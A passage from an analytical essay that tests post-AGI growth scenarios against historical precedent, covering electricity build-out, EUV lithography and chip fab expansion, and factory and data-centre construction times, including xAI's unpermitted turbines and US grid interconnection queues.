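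Nobody knows the ceiling in advance, and very different ceilings fit the early data equally well. *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power* (Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2021) therefore measures the steepest slope. Jessica Jewell, one of the team, explains in Chalmers University of Technology's *Expansion of wind and solar power too slow to stop climate change* that the usual measure, the time to market saturation, doesn't work when nobody knows where saturation is. The team fitted S-curves to data from the 60 largest countries, which generate about 95% of the world's electricity, and divided each maximum slope by the country's total supply.

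At its fastest, onshore wind added output equal to 0.8% of total electricity supply a year on average across countries, with half of the countries between 0.6% and 1.1%. Solar peaked at 0.6%, with half between 0.4% and 0.9%. In half of the climate scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 °C, solar grows worldwide by more than 1.4% of supply a year, and in a quarter it grows by more than 3.3%. Countries that adopted the technologies later went through the early stages faster but did not reach higher peak growth rates.

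The solar result is out of date. In *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, the IEA expects solar output to rise by more than 600 TWh a year up to 2030, which is about 2% of present world electricity supply. Growth for the whole world would then be more than three times the average national peak that Cherp and colleagues found, and above the rate in half of their climate scenarios. On the same measure, China averaged 2.2% a year between 2022 and 2024. Hungary, a late adopter, raised solar from about 7% of its generation in 2020 to about 25% in 2024, or more than 4 percentage points a year.

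Solar panels had become much cheaper, and in many countries installation was still accelerating when the data ended. A fitted peak is reliable only once a country has passed it. The finding for wind looks more reliable. The IEA expects renewables to add around 1,000 TWh a year, with less than 400 TWh of that coming from wind, hydropower and other non-solar sources.

Cherp and colleagues also measured growth relative to the existing market, where one source can expand only until it has displaced the others. If an economy doubles its electricity use, every source has room to grow further. The peak growth rates they found are therefore weak evidence against a post-AGI scenario, and growth in total generation is a better comparison.

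### The AI forecast is within precedent

Under the Berkeley forecast, data centres would need an additional 8.7 GW of average output each year. American utilities added slightly more than that per year in the 1960s, when the power system was about a quarter of its present size. The data centres' additional need equals 1.6% of generation a year, less than a quarter of the 1960s rate. The top of the forecast range, 843 TWh, would require 12.4 GW a year, which is about 40% more than utilities added in the 1960s but only a little over 2% of generation.

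The 17.4 GW of new grid connections a year is about half the capacity that American companies built per year during the gas boom. It is also less than half of what the US added in 2024, if Wang's tenfold comparison with China is right. A grid connection does not need an equal amount of new generating capacity. But the IEA calculates that a data centre running on its own gas plant has to build 30% to 70% more capacity than it uses, so that the power stays on when a turbine fails.

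The North American grid reliability body's forecast implies that electricity demand outside data centres will also grow, by 926 TWh by 2030, according to Smith and colleagues. With data centres included, demand would rise by about 230 TWh a year, or 26 GW of average power. That is three times the absolute growth of the 1960s, though the growth rate of about 5% a year is lower than that decade's 7%. The IEA forecasts much slower growth in American demand, at nearly 2% a year, with data centres responsible for about half, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*.

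Data centres could also use existing power plants, since utilities build enough to meet demand in the few hottest or coldest hours of the year. According to Ostrovsky, the grid would have room for another 76 GW if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, all of it at peak times. Under the Berkeley forecast, data centres will need a little over 100 GW of new connections by 2030, so this could cover nearly three-quarters of them. Ostrovsky notes that cutting consumption at peak times is difficult, which is why operators are not already doing it.

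American builders have added generating capacity faster than the forecast requires, so the amount of building is not a good reason to reject it. The forecast could still fail if a particular site has to wait years for its turbine or grid connection, but that is a problem of timing and permission.

### Doubling American electricity is not

Binder's four-year doubling is a much bigger claim. In the IEA's economic model, AI raises world energy demand by only 1% to 4% in 2035, because most of the extra growth is in office work and other services. Binder's doubling assumes that AI fills factories with machines, which use far more power than services do.

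Americans used about 4,100 TWh of electricity in 2024. Doubling that in four years requires growth of 19% a year, which means adding nearly 800 TWh in the first year and 1,300 TWh in the fourth. The average increase is just over 1,000 TWh a year, about as much as the IEA expects all of the world's renewables together to add annually.

Whether this doubling would exceed precedent, and by how much, depends heavily on the measure. The country has roughly 1,250 GW of power plants, so with today's mix of sources it would add about 310 GW of capacity a year, less than China adds now. Average output would have to rise by 117 GW a year, 1.6 times China's recent pace. The percentage growth rate of output would be about a quarter higher than China's between 2002 and 2007, and output per person would have to grow five times as fast as it did in France and three times as fast as in the Emirates.

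Comparing capacity makes the build-out look easier than it is, because China's additions are mostly wind and solar, which on average produce far less than their rated capacity. If the United States met the whole increase with solar power at a capacity factor of 25%, it would need about 470 GW of panels a year, plus batteries. Chinese factories can already make more than 1,000 GW of panels a year, so the United States could get enough if it were willing to import them. Installing them and connecting them to customers would be harder. With gas plants that run 60% of the time, the country would need about 195 GW a year, six times the pace of the gas boom.

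The doubling requires growth only moderately faster than China's, but in an economy that already uses about nine times as much electricity per person as China did at the start of its build-out. Binder's next doubling, in two years, would be much faster than any of these records. It requires growth of 41% a year (g = 0.35, two and a half times China's best), and builders would have to add the equivalent of today's entire American power system every year.

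### Weak demand or hard limits

Believers in rapid growth can reply that most of these records come from places where few people wanted more power. In the United States, both generation and demand have barely grown for two decades. Ostrovsky notes that the price of electricity stayed roughly flat after inflation, when it should have risen if people had wanted more power than utilities could supply. Electricity is also a small part of the cost of an AI data centre, so operators who can afford the chips can pay a lot to get power quickly. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* argues that the country is technically capable of building the gas wells, pipelines and plants that AI needs, and that the main obstacles are institutional and regulatory.

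This is a good argument about the United States. The gas boom ended because companies had built too many plants, so American builders could probably have sustained more than 33 GW a year if demand had held steady. Demand now seems to be outrunning supply in some regions. In the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, wholesale electricity prices in the first quarter of 2026 were 76% higher than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Some observers blame the grid operator's forecasts instead, because prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many new data centres.

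This argument is weaker for the French and Chinese records, because those were already crash programmes. After the 1973 oil shock, the French government decided to replace oil with nuclear power, and the state utility ordered dozens of nearly identical reactors. In China, electricity demand exceeded supply by so much that factories faced blackouts in 2003 and 2004. State companies built coal plants as fast as they could, with cheap finance and plenty of workers. Another sudden rise in demand would not have sped them up much, since they were already responding to one.

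China's programme is a better test than France's of how fast builders can work. France slowed its reactor orders in the 1980s when it became clear that the reactors would produce more electricity than the country needed. China had enough customers and labour, and its generation still took five years to double. A future build-out could be faster, because China was also building up its equipment industry at the time and today's solar panels are quicker to install than coal boilers. Robots and AI engineers would also help supply skilled labour, which even China had to train.

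On those assumptions, growing a quarter faster than China's best rate seems achievable, but only if growth starts immediately. If new plants take a year to come online, the doubling must happen in the remaining three years, which requires growth of 26% a year, about 1.7 times China's best rate. If they take two years, the first doubling requires the same growth rate as Binder's second.

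## Expanding the production of advanced chips

A data centre with enough electricity still needs processors, and only a handful of factories can make the best ones. Several post-AGI scenarios assume that AI could quickly multiply what those factories produce. *Plan A by AI 2040* gives the most specific numbers, limiting growth to fourfold a year and setting an American ceiling for 2032 equal to 5 billion of Nvidia's H100 AI processors, which were launched in 2022. The planners would have little reason to set such limits unless they expected industry to reach them.

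An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling. The 30 GW of AI data centres at the end of 2025 could therefore run about 20 million of them. Going from 20 million to 5 billion is a 250-fold increase, which takes about four years if the number quadruples every year. Five billion actual H100s would draw 7,000 GW, twice the world's average electricity use in 2025, so the plan also depends on chips that do far more work per watt.

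Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) treats better chip designs and greater chip production as separate feedback loops. It estimates that production on Earth could grow about 300,000-fold, or about 18 doublings, before reaching physical limits. This is because AI's share of electricity could rise 100-fold and solar power could supply 3,000 times as much energy as people use now. The estimate does not include a timeline.

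### From bare ground to finished processors

A chip factory, or fab, turns discs of silicon called wafers into chips through thousands of steps of coating, printing, etching and cleaning. A leading-edge fab costs $10–25 billion and usually takes two to four years to build. Rough current times are:

| Step | Time | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Building the shell and clean room | 1–2 years | First |
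| Waiting for a lithography machine | 12–18 months | During construction |
| Installing and testing the machine | 3–4 months | Once the clean room is ready |
| Raising the yield of a new process | 1–2 years | Partly after sales begin |
| Processing a wafer | About 3 months | For every wafer |
| Packaging with memory, and testing | 1–2 months | For every processor |

A delay in building the clean room can delay every step that follows. The air in a clean room may contain no more than 10 to 100 particles of half a micron or larger per cubic foot, compared with hundreds of thousands in ordinary room air. Futurum Group's *ASML Q4 FY 2025 Earnings* reports that in early 2026, the Dutch lithography machine maker ASML expected to ship more machines in the second half of the year than in the first, partly because customers' clean rooms weren't ready.

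Yield is the share of chips that work. In the simplest model, defects land on the wafer at random and a single one ruins a chip, so the yield is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. An H100 covers 8.1 square centimetres, close to the largest chip a lithography machine can print. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, only 9% of H100s would be flawless, compared with 74% of one-square-centimetre phone chips. At 0.1 defects, the H100 figure rises to 44%. For a single fab, that improvement would add as many flawless H100s as building four more fabs with the old defect rate. In practice the gain is smaller, because Nvidia sells some defective chips with the faulty sections switched off.

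Engineers raise yield by running wafers, finding defects, changing the process and repeating. A small change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350, and nobody can simulate all the interactions. AGI could analyse each batch much faster and choose better experiments, but it would still have to wait for the wafers. Better instruments can shorten that wait. ASML's *Strategic report* describes an inspection machine with 25 electron beams that can reveal problems up to a month and a half before the electrical tests at the end of the line.

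Processing can also take less than three months. An advanced chip has about 80 patterned layers, each of which takes a day or more, but the wafer spends much of that time in queues. Fabs can roughly halve the time for a few urgent wafers by moving them to the front of each queue, but they can't do that for every wafer at once.

An AI processor then needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips from other companies' fabs. A packaging plant mounts the processor and the stacks side by side on a shared base. Finished output is limited by whichever is scarcest: processors, memory or packaging. Memory seems to be in very short supply at the moment. ASML's chief executive and finance chief said in an interview that its revenue from memory makers will rise by 75% this year, compared with 25% for advanced processor makers (ASML, 2026).

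If robots put up the shell in six months and the new fab copied a process that already works elsewhere, the wait for lithography machines would determine how soon production could start. With installation, wafer processing and packaging included, it would take 19 to 27 months to get from order to finished processors. A fab ordered on the day AGI arrives would therefore add no processors for about a year and a half, unless the machines came faster or another customer gave theirs up.

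### Lithography machines from a single supplier

Lithography prints a circuit by projecting a pattern of light onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The smallest feature it can print in one exposure is about kλ/NA, where λ is the wavelength and NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The factor k depends on the process and is about 0.3 in good practice. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35, which gives features of about 43 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which gives features of about 12 nanometres at the standard low NA of 0.33 and about 7 nanometres at the newer high NA of 0.55.

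EUV light is hard to make and direct. A laser hits tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second and turns them into plasma, which emits the light. Because air and glass absorb EUV light, lithography machines that use it work in a vacuum and have extremely smooth mirrors instead of lenses. ASML is the only company that sells these machines. It buys parts from about 900 suppliers and says in its annual report that it can grow only if its suppliers keep up.

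ASML sold 44 EUV machines in 2024 and 48 in 2025. In July, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at about 65 low-NA machines, planned to increase it by 30% in 2027, and was looking into another 30% for 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* calculates that these increases would bring capacity to 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that by October, customers wanted more machines than this. *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) adds that ASML is considering a larger increase for 2028. Some customers also want to order machines for 2029 and 2030, according to the same article, though they could still change their minds.

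How much chipmakers can print depends on all the machines they own, not just those bought that year. ASML sold roughly 300 EUV machines between 2018, when it shipped the first one for mass production, and the end of 2025. Adding 65, then 85, then 110 machines in successive years increases the total by 22–24% a year. ASML also rates its current model at 230 wafers an hour, up from 160 for the previous one. If the existing 300 machines average 160 and the new ones run at 230, total printing capacity grows by about 31% a year and doubles in 2.6 years.

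Software upgrades can add to printing capacity almost at once, because they take up little machine time. But newer chips need more EUV exposures per wafer, so the number of finished wafers will probably grow more slowly than printing capacity.

### Taiwan, Arizona and the next fabs

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, broke ground on its first 5-nanometre fab at home in Tainan in January 2018 and began volume production there in the spring of 2020, about 27 months later. An advanced fab it built in Arizona took about 43 months, from the start of construction in April 2021 to volume production in the last quarter of 2024.

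The Arizona fab was technically easier, because TSMC was already running a very similar process in Taiwan, while the Tainan fab introduced a new one. TSMC blamed much of the delay on a shortage of workers who knew how to install the equipment. Since the same company built both fabs, the extra 16 months must come mostly from labour, permits and local suppliers, and AGI and a willing government could reduce those delays. The 27 months are therefore a better estimate of how long a well-run project takes today.

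The newest projects aren't obviously faster, even though demand for chips is very strong. TSMC's second Arizona fab is due to start production in the second half of 2027. The memory maker Micron broke ground in New York in January 2026 and planned to produce its first wafers there around 2030.

The most ambitious proposal is Elon Musk's "Terafab", which would start with 100,000 wafers a month and eventually process a million. At 20 EUV exposures per wafer, the first stage needs 2 million exposures a month. A machine running nonstop at its rated speed would make about 168,000, so the fab would need at least 12 machines. At a more realistic average of 100 wafers an hour, it would need 27, or about 40% of ASML's 2026 output. Processing a million wafers a month would take between 120 and 270 machines, or about two to four years of ASML's output at the 2026 rate.

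### One engineer's estimate of the speed-up

An engineer who develops AI models for one of Samsung's American fabs has estimated how much AGI would speed up the growth of advanced chip capacity, assuming it can do all digital office work at ten times human speed. The industry association SEMI forecasts that this capacity will grow by 14% a year. The engineer thinks AGI would raise that growth rate by only 20% to 30% over the next two or three years, to between 16.8% and 18.2%. At those rates, capacity would double in a little over four years instead of 5.3.

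The reasons are mostly the waits already described. ASML's suppliers need time to expand, and assembling an EUV machine takes four to five months. Some faults show up only after equipment has run for weeks, or when a fab is processing a thousand wafers a day. The engineer thinks humanoid robots would add little, because advanced fabs already run automatically except for repairs, and a new technician can learn the basics in eight to ten weeks.

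The engineer is 70–80% confident about the bottlenecks but much less sure about what AGI could do, and calls the growth figure a guess. Companies keep much of the relevant data secret.

The bottlenecks are convincing reasons to expect a delay, but they don't imply any particular growth rate. A fab that takes three years to build adds no capacity for three years. Whether the industry then opens five fabs or fifty depends on how many it started building.

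The 14% baseline also looks too low. On ASML's plans, EUV printing capacity is on course to grow by about 31% a year, well above the growth rate the engineer expects with AGI. The outlook changed because customers wanted many more machines. The engineer would reconsider if AGI helped ASML reach more than 200 EUV machines a year within two years. ASML may reach 110 a year by 2028 without AGI.

### How Nvidia doubled its sales

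Nvidia's revenue grew much faster than any fab. Xinhua, in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice the figure of a year earlier, with data centres supplying about 93% of it. This is possible because the supply of AI computation is a product of three things:

AI computation = advanced wafers × share of them used for AI × computation per wafer

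New fabs and machines raise the number of advanced wafers, but not AI's share of them or Nvidia's revenue per wafer. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of advanced wafers rises by 15% in a year and AI's share goes from 20% to 28%. The number of AI wafers then rises by 61%, and Nvidia would need to earn only 24% more per wafer to double its revenue. Revenue is a rough measure of computation because it also depends on prices and on sales of networking equipment.

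The quickest way to make more AI chips is to move wafers from phones and laptops to AI, since the fabs already exist, but chipmakers can do this only once. TSMC said that AI processors brought in a high-teens percentage of its revenue in 2025. If they used about the same share of its advanced wafers, a complete switch to AI would raise AI chip output a little more than fivefold. The potential gain shrinks every year as AI's share rises. If AI already uses half of the wafers when AGI arrives, switching the rest would only double output.

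Computation per wafer improves unevenly from one chip generation to the next. The H100 does about three times as many 16-bit calculations per second as Nvidia's previous flagship, the A100, on a slightly smaller piece of silicon. Its successor, the B200, does about 2.3 times as many 8-bit calculations per second as the H100, but it uses two large pieces of silicon, so the gain per wafer is only 14%. The B200 can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which doubles its speed when the AI works well enough at the lower precision. AGI would probably help most with chip design, because design work requires no new buildings. But a fab still takes months to make a new chip before anyone can test it.

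### Can output grow fourfold a year?

Multiplying the three terms gives a rough upper estimate of how fast AI computation could grow after AGI. The table assumes that printing capacity keeps growing at 31% a year, every advanced wafer goes to AI, computation per wafer doubles or triples every two years, and memory and packaging keep up.

| Source of growth | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
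| More wafers | ×1.7 | ×2.9 |
| Better chips | ×2 to ×3 | ×4 to ×9 |
| Switching wafers to AI, from a fifth of the total | ×5 | ×5 |
| Total, starting from a fifth | ×17 to ×26 | ×58 to ×130 |
| Switching wafers to AI, from half of the total | ×2 | ×2 |
| Total, starting from half | ×7 to ×10 | ×23 to ×52 |
| *Needed for fourfold growth a year* | ×16 | ×256 |

Growing fourfold a year for two years is just about possible if AI starts with a small share of advanced wafers and people accept almost no new phones or laptops. Four years of such growth is not possible at the planned rate of expansion, which would multiply the number of wafers by 2.9. The number would have to grow by a factor of 6 to 13 if AI starts with a fifth of the wafers, or 14 to 32 if it starts with half.

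ASML could try to expand as arms makers did in the Second World War. With Denain and Rivière's acceleration factors of 1.4 to 2.2, its output would multiply by 1.8 to 2.9 each year instead of growing by 30%. If AGI arrives at the end of 2028 and the acceleration takes a year to begin, the stock of EUV machines would be 4 to 10 times as large four years later. That range overlaps with the easier requirement but not the harder one.

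The comparison with tank production is also generous, because making advanced chips depends on mirrors that only one firm can polish, and making tanks did not. Fourfold annual growth for four years therefore seems too fast unless AI finds another way to print chips or a much better way to use them. A tenfold rise in two or three years is much more plausible.

### Whether chips hold back the rest of the economy

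A chip industry that is slow to expand would not necessarily hold back the whole economy. One reader of Binder's work on automated growth suggested that doubling chip production might be the main obstacle to doubling everything else. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, even if they cost much more than expected, and that a sector can make up for long lead times by producing more in parallel.

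The figures in *The AI Industrial Explosion* show why the share might be small. Its central estimate is that replacing one worker takes 0.23 petaflops (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ calculations a second), averaged over the year. An H100 delivers about 2 petaflops at 8-bit precision, so it could replace eight or nine workers, and the 20 million H100-equivalents of 2025 could replace about 170 million. Replacing all the world's 3.6 billion workers would take roughly 400 million H100s. Doing this with newer servers, at $425,000 each including their share of the data centre, would cost about $12 trillion, or around a tenth of the world's annual output.

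However, the central estimate depends on a guess about how much computation it takes to match a human brain, and the true figure could plausibly be a hundred times higher or lower. At the high end, replacing everyone would take 40 billion H100s, and chips would be one of the largest investments in the economy. Binder accepts that growth would be much slower if computing cost a thousand times more, but expects costs to keep falling.

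The argument about building in parallel is sound for an economy that is already growing steadily. If output grows at rate g and a machine takes L years to deliver, its makers must start e^(gL) machines for each one they finish. With a lead time of 18 months, that is about 2.8 machines if output doubles every year and 8 if it quadruples. The unfinished machines tie up money and factory space, but they don't stop growth.

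The transition is harder because nobody has started building the extra machines yet. The reader replied that everything depends on whether a huge increase in spending can rapidly expand a very complex sector with long lead times, and that chips might become the bottleneck at, say, the fourth doubling rather than the first. The two positions are compatible, because Binder was describing how fast an economy could grow once its industries were in the right proportions and had not examined the chip industry's transition in detail. The reader's worry seems more relevant for the first few years after AGI, particularly if AI needs much more computation than the central estimate.

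Another commenter pointed out that EUV production might be hard to expand quickly, while production of older kinds of chip is not. Robots, vehicles and power equipment need many chips to control motors, read sensors and switch currents, and most of these don't require EUV. ASML expects to ship about 130 DUV immersion machines this year, twice as many as its EUV machines, and is planning or considering the same percentage increases for them. A shortage of EUV machines would therefore limit the number of AI workers much more than the number of motors or solar panels.

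Even AI can run on chips made with older technology, though less efficiently. The A100, which TSMC made without EUV, is about a third as fast as the H100 and uses a little over half the power. A country that could not get EUV machines would need about three times as many processors for the same computation and 80% more electricity to run them.

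## The same kind of facility built quickly and slowly

TSMC took 16 months longer to get a fab running in Arizona than in Taiwan, mostly because of labour, permits and local suppliers. Comparisons like this help test the claim in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that robot crews could plausibly finish a factory in three to six months. Similar projects in the West usually take two years or more. The claim is much more believable if most of that time is spent waiting than if most of it is spent working.

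An analyst can split a lead time into permits and decisions, time in a queue, physical work, and testing, and then compare the same kind of facility in different places. The fastest good example sets an upper bound on how long the physical work must take. If one crew finished it in nine months, it can't need more than nine, and it may need less, because even quick projects waste some time. Process-time floors, such as the time concrete takes to harden, limit how much shorter it can be. An example is good only if the builders finished the whole job, because the bound comes out too low if they left part of it for later.

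### Tesla in Shanghai and near Berlin

Tesla's Shanghai car factory is the usual example of fast construction, but writers usually cite one of two different build times for it, 168 days or Denain and Rivière's eight months to trial cars. The 168 days almost certainly refers to the time taken to connect the factory's electricity supply. Monika (2019), in *Tesla's Gigafactory 3 in Shanghai enters construction spurt*, reported that 168 workdays passed between Tesla's application for a power connection and the substation going live in October 2019. The summary of Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* (2019) shortened this to 168 working days from permits to a finished plant, and Caixin Global (2021) later gave the same figure as the time to build the factory.

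The factory itself took longer. Builders broke ground on 7 January 2019, according to Xinhua's *Tesla Breaks Ground on Gigafactory in Shanghai* (2019). Elon Musk said on Tesla's *TSLA Q3 2019 Earnings Call* (2019) that trial production had begun that October, with four cars. That was about nine months after groundbreaking, slightly more than Denain and Rivière's figure of eight. Tesla's *Q3 2019 Update* (2019) gives ten months to "production ready". The plant went into regular operation in January 2020, after twelve months, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla battery Megafactory in Shanghai launches production* (2025). Tesla built quickly again with the battery factory in that title, which is in the same district and took nine months from groundbreaking to operation.

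Tesla's German plant is a useful comparison because it has the same owner and the same planned output, about 500,000 cars a year. The dates for the German plant come from DW's *Elon Musk hosts Tesla Gigafactory opening* (2022) and Clean Energy Wire.

| | Shanghai | Grünheide, near Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement or announcement | July 2018 | November 2019 |
| Start of construction | January 2019 | May 2020 |
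| Planned opening | End of 2019 | July 2021 |
| Regular operation | January 2020 | March 2022 |
| Construction start to operation | 12 months | 22 months |
| Whole wait | 18 months | 28 months |

The German plant took ten months longer to build. Tesla had planned on 14 months, so two of the ten extra months were planned and eight came from delays. Regulators and courts caused some of the delays. IndustryWeek's *Tesla Finally Gets Green Light to Start Production in Germany* (2022) describes court orders that stopped work to protect lizards and snakes, and disputes over water in an area with recent droughts. But Tesla also changed its application to add a battery plant, and Clean Energy Wire blames construction delays as well as missing permits. Permits therefore account for at most eight of the ten months. They didn't delay the start of construction, because Tesla began work under about 20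 preliminary permits and accepted the risk that the final one might never come.

Shanghai also looks a little faster than it was. The substation started with an eighth of the power the full factory would need, and in October 2019 the plant had equipment for 150,000 cars a year. Tesla had already learned to make the car in California, where it struggled for months to reach the weekly output it planned for Shanghai. Nine months is a good upper bound on speed for the first phase of a familiar design. The first factory for a new kind of robot would probably take longer, because engineers would still be working out how to run the line.

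### From nine months to three

Finishing in six months means cutting a third from the time Tesla took to start producing trial cars, and finishing in three means working three times as fast as Tesla did. Robot crews could work all night and install sections prefabricated in other factories.

Concrete would still need time to harden. Engineers usually rate it by its strength after 28 days, although ordinary mixes reach about two-thirds of that strength in a week, and heat or special mixes can shorten that to a day or two. Suppose a factory needs three pours, and each has to harden before the next step. Hardening takes 12 weeks if each pour gets 28 days, which is nearly the whole three months, but three weeks if each gets a week. Crews can also avoid much of the wait by using beams and panels that hardened elsewhere while they were preparing the ground.

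Concrete doesn't rule out building a simple assembly plant in three months, but that figure is a guess about what robots could do, since nobody has yet seen them build a factory. Six months seems achievable for a repeat design if the land, power and machines are ready. Steelworks and chemical plants would take longer because furnace linings have to cure and catalysts need conditioning before full production.

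### A data centre in four months

The best-known data centre built quickly is Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to Elon Musk's AI company xAI. The company chose the site in March 2024 and had the first computers running in July, 122 days later. It used an empty appliance factory, so the 122 days included installing chips, cooling and wiring, but not constructing the building's shell.

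xAI also started without waiting for permanent power. It brought in gas turbines, and the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, written by lawyers who oppose the company, sets out what followed. xAI began installing turbines in June 2024 without air permits and applied for permission to run 15 of them in January 2025. In April, photographs from the air showed 35 on the site, and thermal images showed more than 30 running. The county approved 15 in July 2025, a year after the data centre opened, by which time xAI had removed the others. The company had relied on a local rule that let generators run for up to 364 days without a permit, according to TechSpot's *EPA shuts down xAI's off-grid turbine loophole at Colossus data center*. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stated that even temporary turbines need one.

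The second data centre, Colossus 2, followed the same pattern on a larger scale. Its turbines stand just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. State officials approved 41 of them in March 2026, but *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July that regulators' emails showed another 59 without permits. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* reported that dozens of temporary turbines were still powering the expansion in September. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, is suing over 27 turbines, and a federal judge has refused to dismiss the case, according to Law360's *XAI Fails To Dodge Miss. NAACP Pollution Suit*.

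Skipping the permits may not have saved much time. Approval took about six months in Tennessee and eight weeks in Mississippi. If xAI had applied when it chose the Memphis site and waited six months, Colossus would have opened in September 2024 instead of July. A permit for all 35 turbines might have taken longer and required better pollution controls. Even so, it looks feasible to open a large data centre in an existing building within six to nine months without breaking any rules, provided the turbines and chips are available.

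The incentive to skip permits is still strong. Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI 'Colossus' Data Center* (2026) reports that the lawsuit seeks up to $124,400 per day of violation, or about $45 million a year. That is a small sum for a company whose chips, worth billions of dollars, would otherwise sit idle.

### Five years to connect a power plant

Most American power plants can't avoid the grid the way xAI did. Before a developer can connect one, the grid operator studies how it would affect the network, what new equipment it would need and who should pay, as Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025) explains. The list of projects in this process is called the interconnection queue.

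The American Public Power Association reported the lab's newest figures in July 2026. At the end of 2025, the queue held 2,061 GW of power plants and batteries, more than one and a half times the capacity of all the country's power plants. The median project that signed a connection agreement in 2025 had waited well over three years for it, and plants took more than five years to start operating. By the end of 2025, developers had withdrawn 75% of the capacity they proposed between 2000 and 2020, and only 13% was running.

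Little of this time is spent on construction. The median time in the queue rose from 20 months in 2005 to 60 months in 2025, according to Advanced Energy United (2026), a business association, but solar farms and gas plants do not take three times as long to build. Part of the increase is probably physical, because the grid had more spare capacity in 2005 and new plants now more often need new lines. But much of it came from how operators ran the queue. They studied projects one at a time, in order of application. Applying was cheap, so developers submitted speculative requests, and when they withdrew one, the operator often had to redo the studies for the projects behind it.

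In 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission told grid operators to study projects in groups, with firm deadlines, deposits and penalties for withdrawing. S&P Global (2026) found that California's queue fell from 363 to 182 GW in three years. PJM, which runs the grid in the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest, made every project left over from its old queue reapply by 27 April 2026, and removed the 43 GW of projects that didn't. PJM and two other operators have set up temporary fast tracks for the plants that the grid needs most.

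Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) found that plants that opened in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years in the queue, down from 5.5 in 2025. This is weak evidence that the new rules are working, since most of those plants applied before the rules existed. Withdrawn projects provide stronger evidence. They had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, down from 35, so developers are finding out much sooner that a project won't work.

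Texas uses the same equipment and suppliers as other places, but its rules let power plants connect to the grid faster. pv magazine (2026) attributes the faster connections to an approach called "connect and manage". A plant can connect before the wider network has room for everything it might produce, and the operator cuts its output when the lines are full. Elsewhere, plants often have to wait for network upgrades first. The Texan approach doesn't increase the amount of power a line can carry, but it lets the plant sell electricity while it waits for a bigger one.

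### When a queue is physical

Buyers of large gas turbines and transformers also wait several years, mostly because other orders are ahead of theirs. The wait for a new order is roughly the number of orders ahead of it divided by the maker's annual output. A company with 300 orders that finishes 100 machines a year will quote three years, even if each machine spends only three months in the factory. Binder's growth model uses about three months for a large transformer and leaves out the rest of the wait, which it attributes to the queue.

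This is reasonable for a single important customer, who can pay to go to the front of the queue, but not for a whole economy, because not everyone can be first. If buyers want four times as many transformers as makers now produce, and makers can double their output every two years, meeting the demand will take four years. Each transformer still takes three months to build, and no regulator is involved, but the four-year delay in the suppliers' factories is as physical as any other construction time.

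A scenario should therefore use the time suppliers need to expand, which is usually shorter than today's quoted wait but longer than the time to make one machine. That time depends on what is holding suppliers back. If turbine makers are building few new factories because they remember how the last gas boom ended, firm orders would persuade them to build more. If they are short of turbine blades, which only a few foundries can cast, the foundries have to expand first. ASML's lithography machines are the extreme case, with one maker and one supplier of mirrors.

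Buyers can sometimes switch to another product. For example, xAI used mobile gas turbines, which *Musk faces another lawsuit over data center power* (Wittenberg, 2026) describes as about the size of a bus. These turbines were available, though they usually burn more gas per unit of electricity than a large modern power station.

### What goes when the rules go

In the fast version of Binder's model, AGI removes all regulatory and administrative time and does the physical work at the fastest speeds on record. By contrast, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that the economic effects of AI will take decades even if AI itself improves quickly, because safety, learning and institutions limit the pace. In a later guide in their newsletter of the same name, they add that many of these limits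 lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

Their best example of the value of testing is a program that the health software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. The program relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't noticed the illness yet. More testing on the same records would not have exposed the mistake. They also point to self-driving cars, which took over two decades to develop because developers could expand road trials only as fast as was safe, and to electric power, which took nearly 40 years to raise measured productivity because owners first had to redesign their factories.

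These examples apply only partly to robots that build factories. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan), Ajeya Cotra gives two reasons why real-world testing is slow: developers have to wait for the data, and people may not want to be test subjects. The second matters much less on a fenced site with no people, where a robot can drop a beam without hurting anyone. Electrification was slow partly because owners had old buildings to replace, and an economy that is putting up new factories anyway can start with the right layout. But developers would still have to wait for data. Tesla could build quickly in Shanghai because it had already made its mistakes in California, and AI would also have to make some of its mistakes in real factories. This is a good reason to doubt a three-month timeline for the first plant of a new kind, but a weaker reason to doubt it for the fiftieth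 copy, and it doesn't by itself imply a timeline of decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some regulation may be too heavy, and Binder keeps some testing. The fast version of the model still allows time to start up steelworks, refineries and other difficult plants, but only about a third as long as it takes now. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Binder about how much of the official process is useful.

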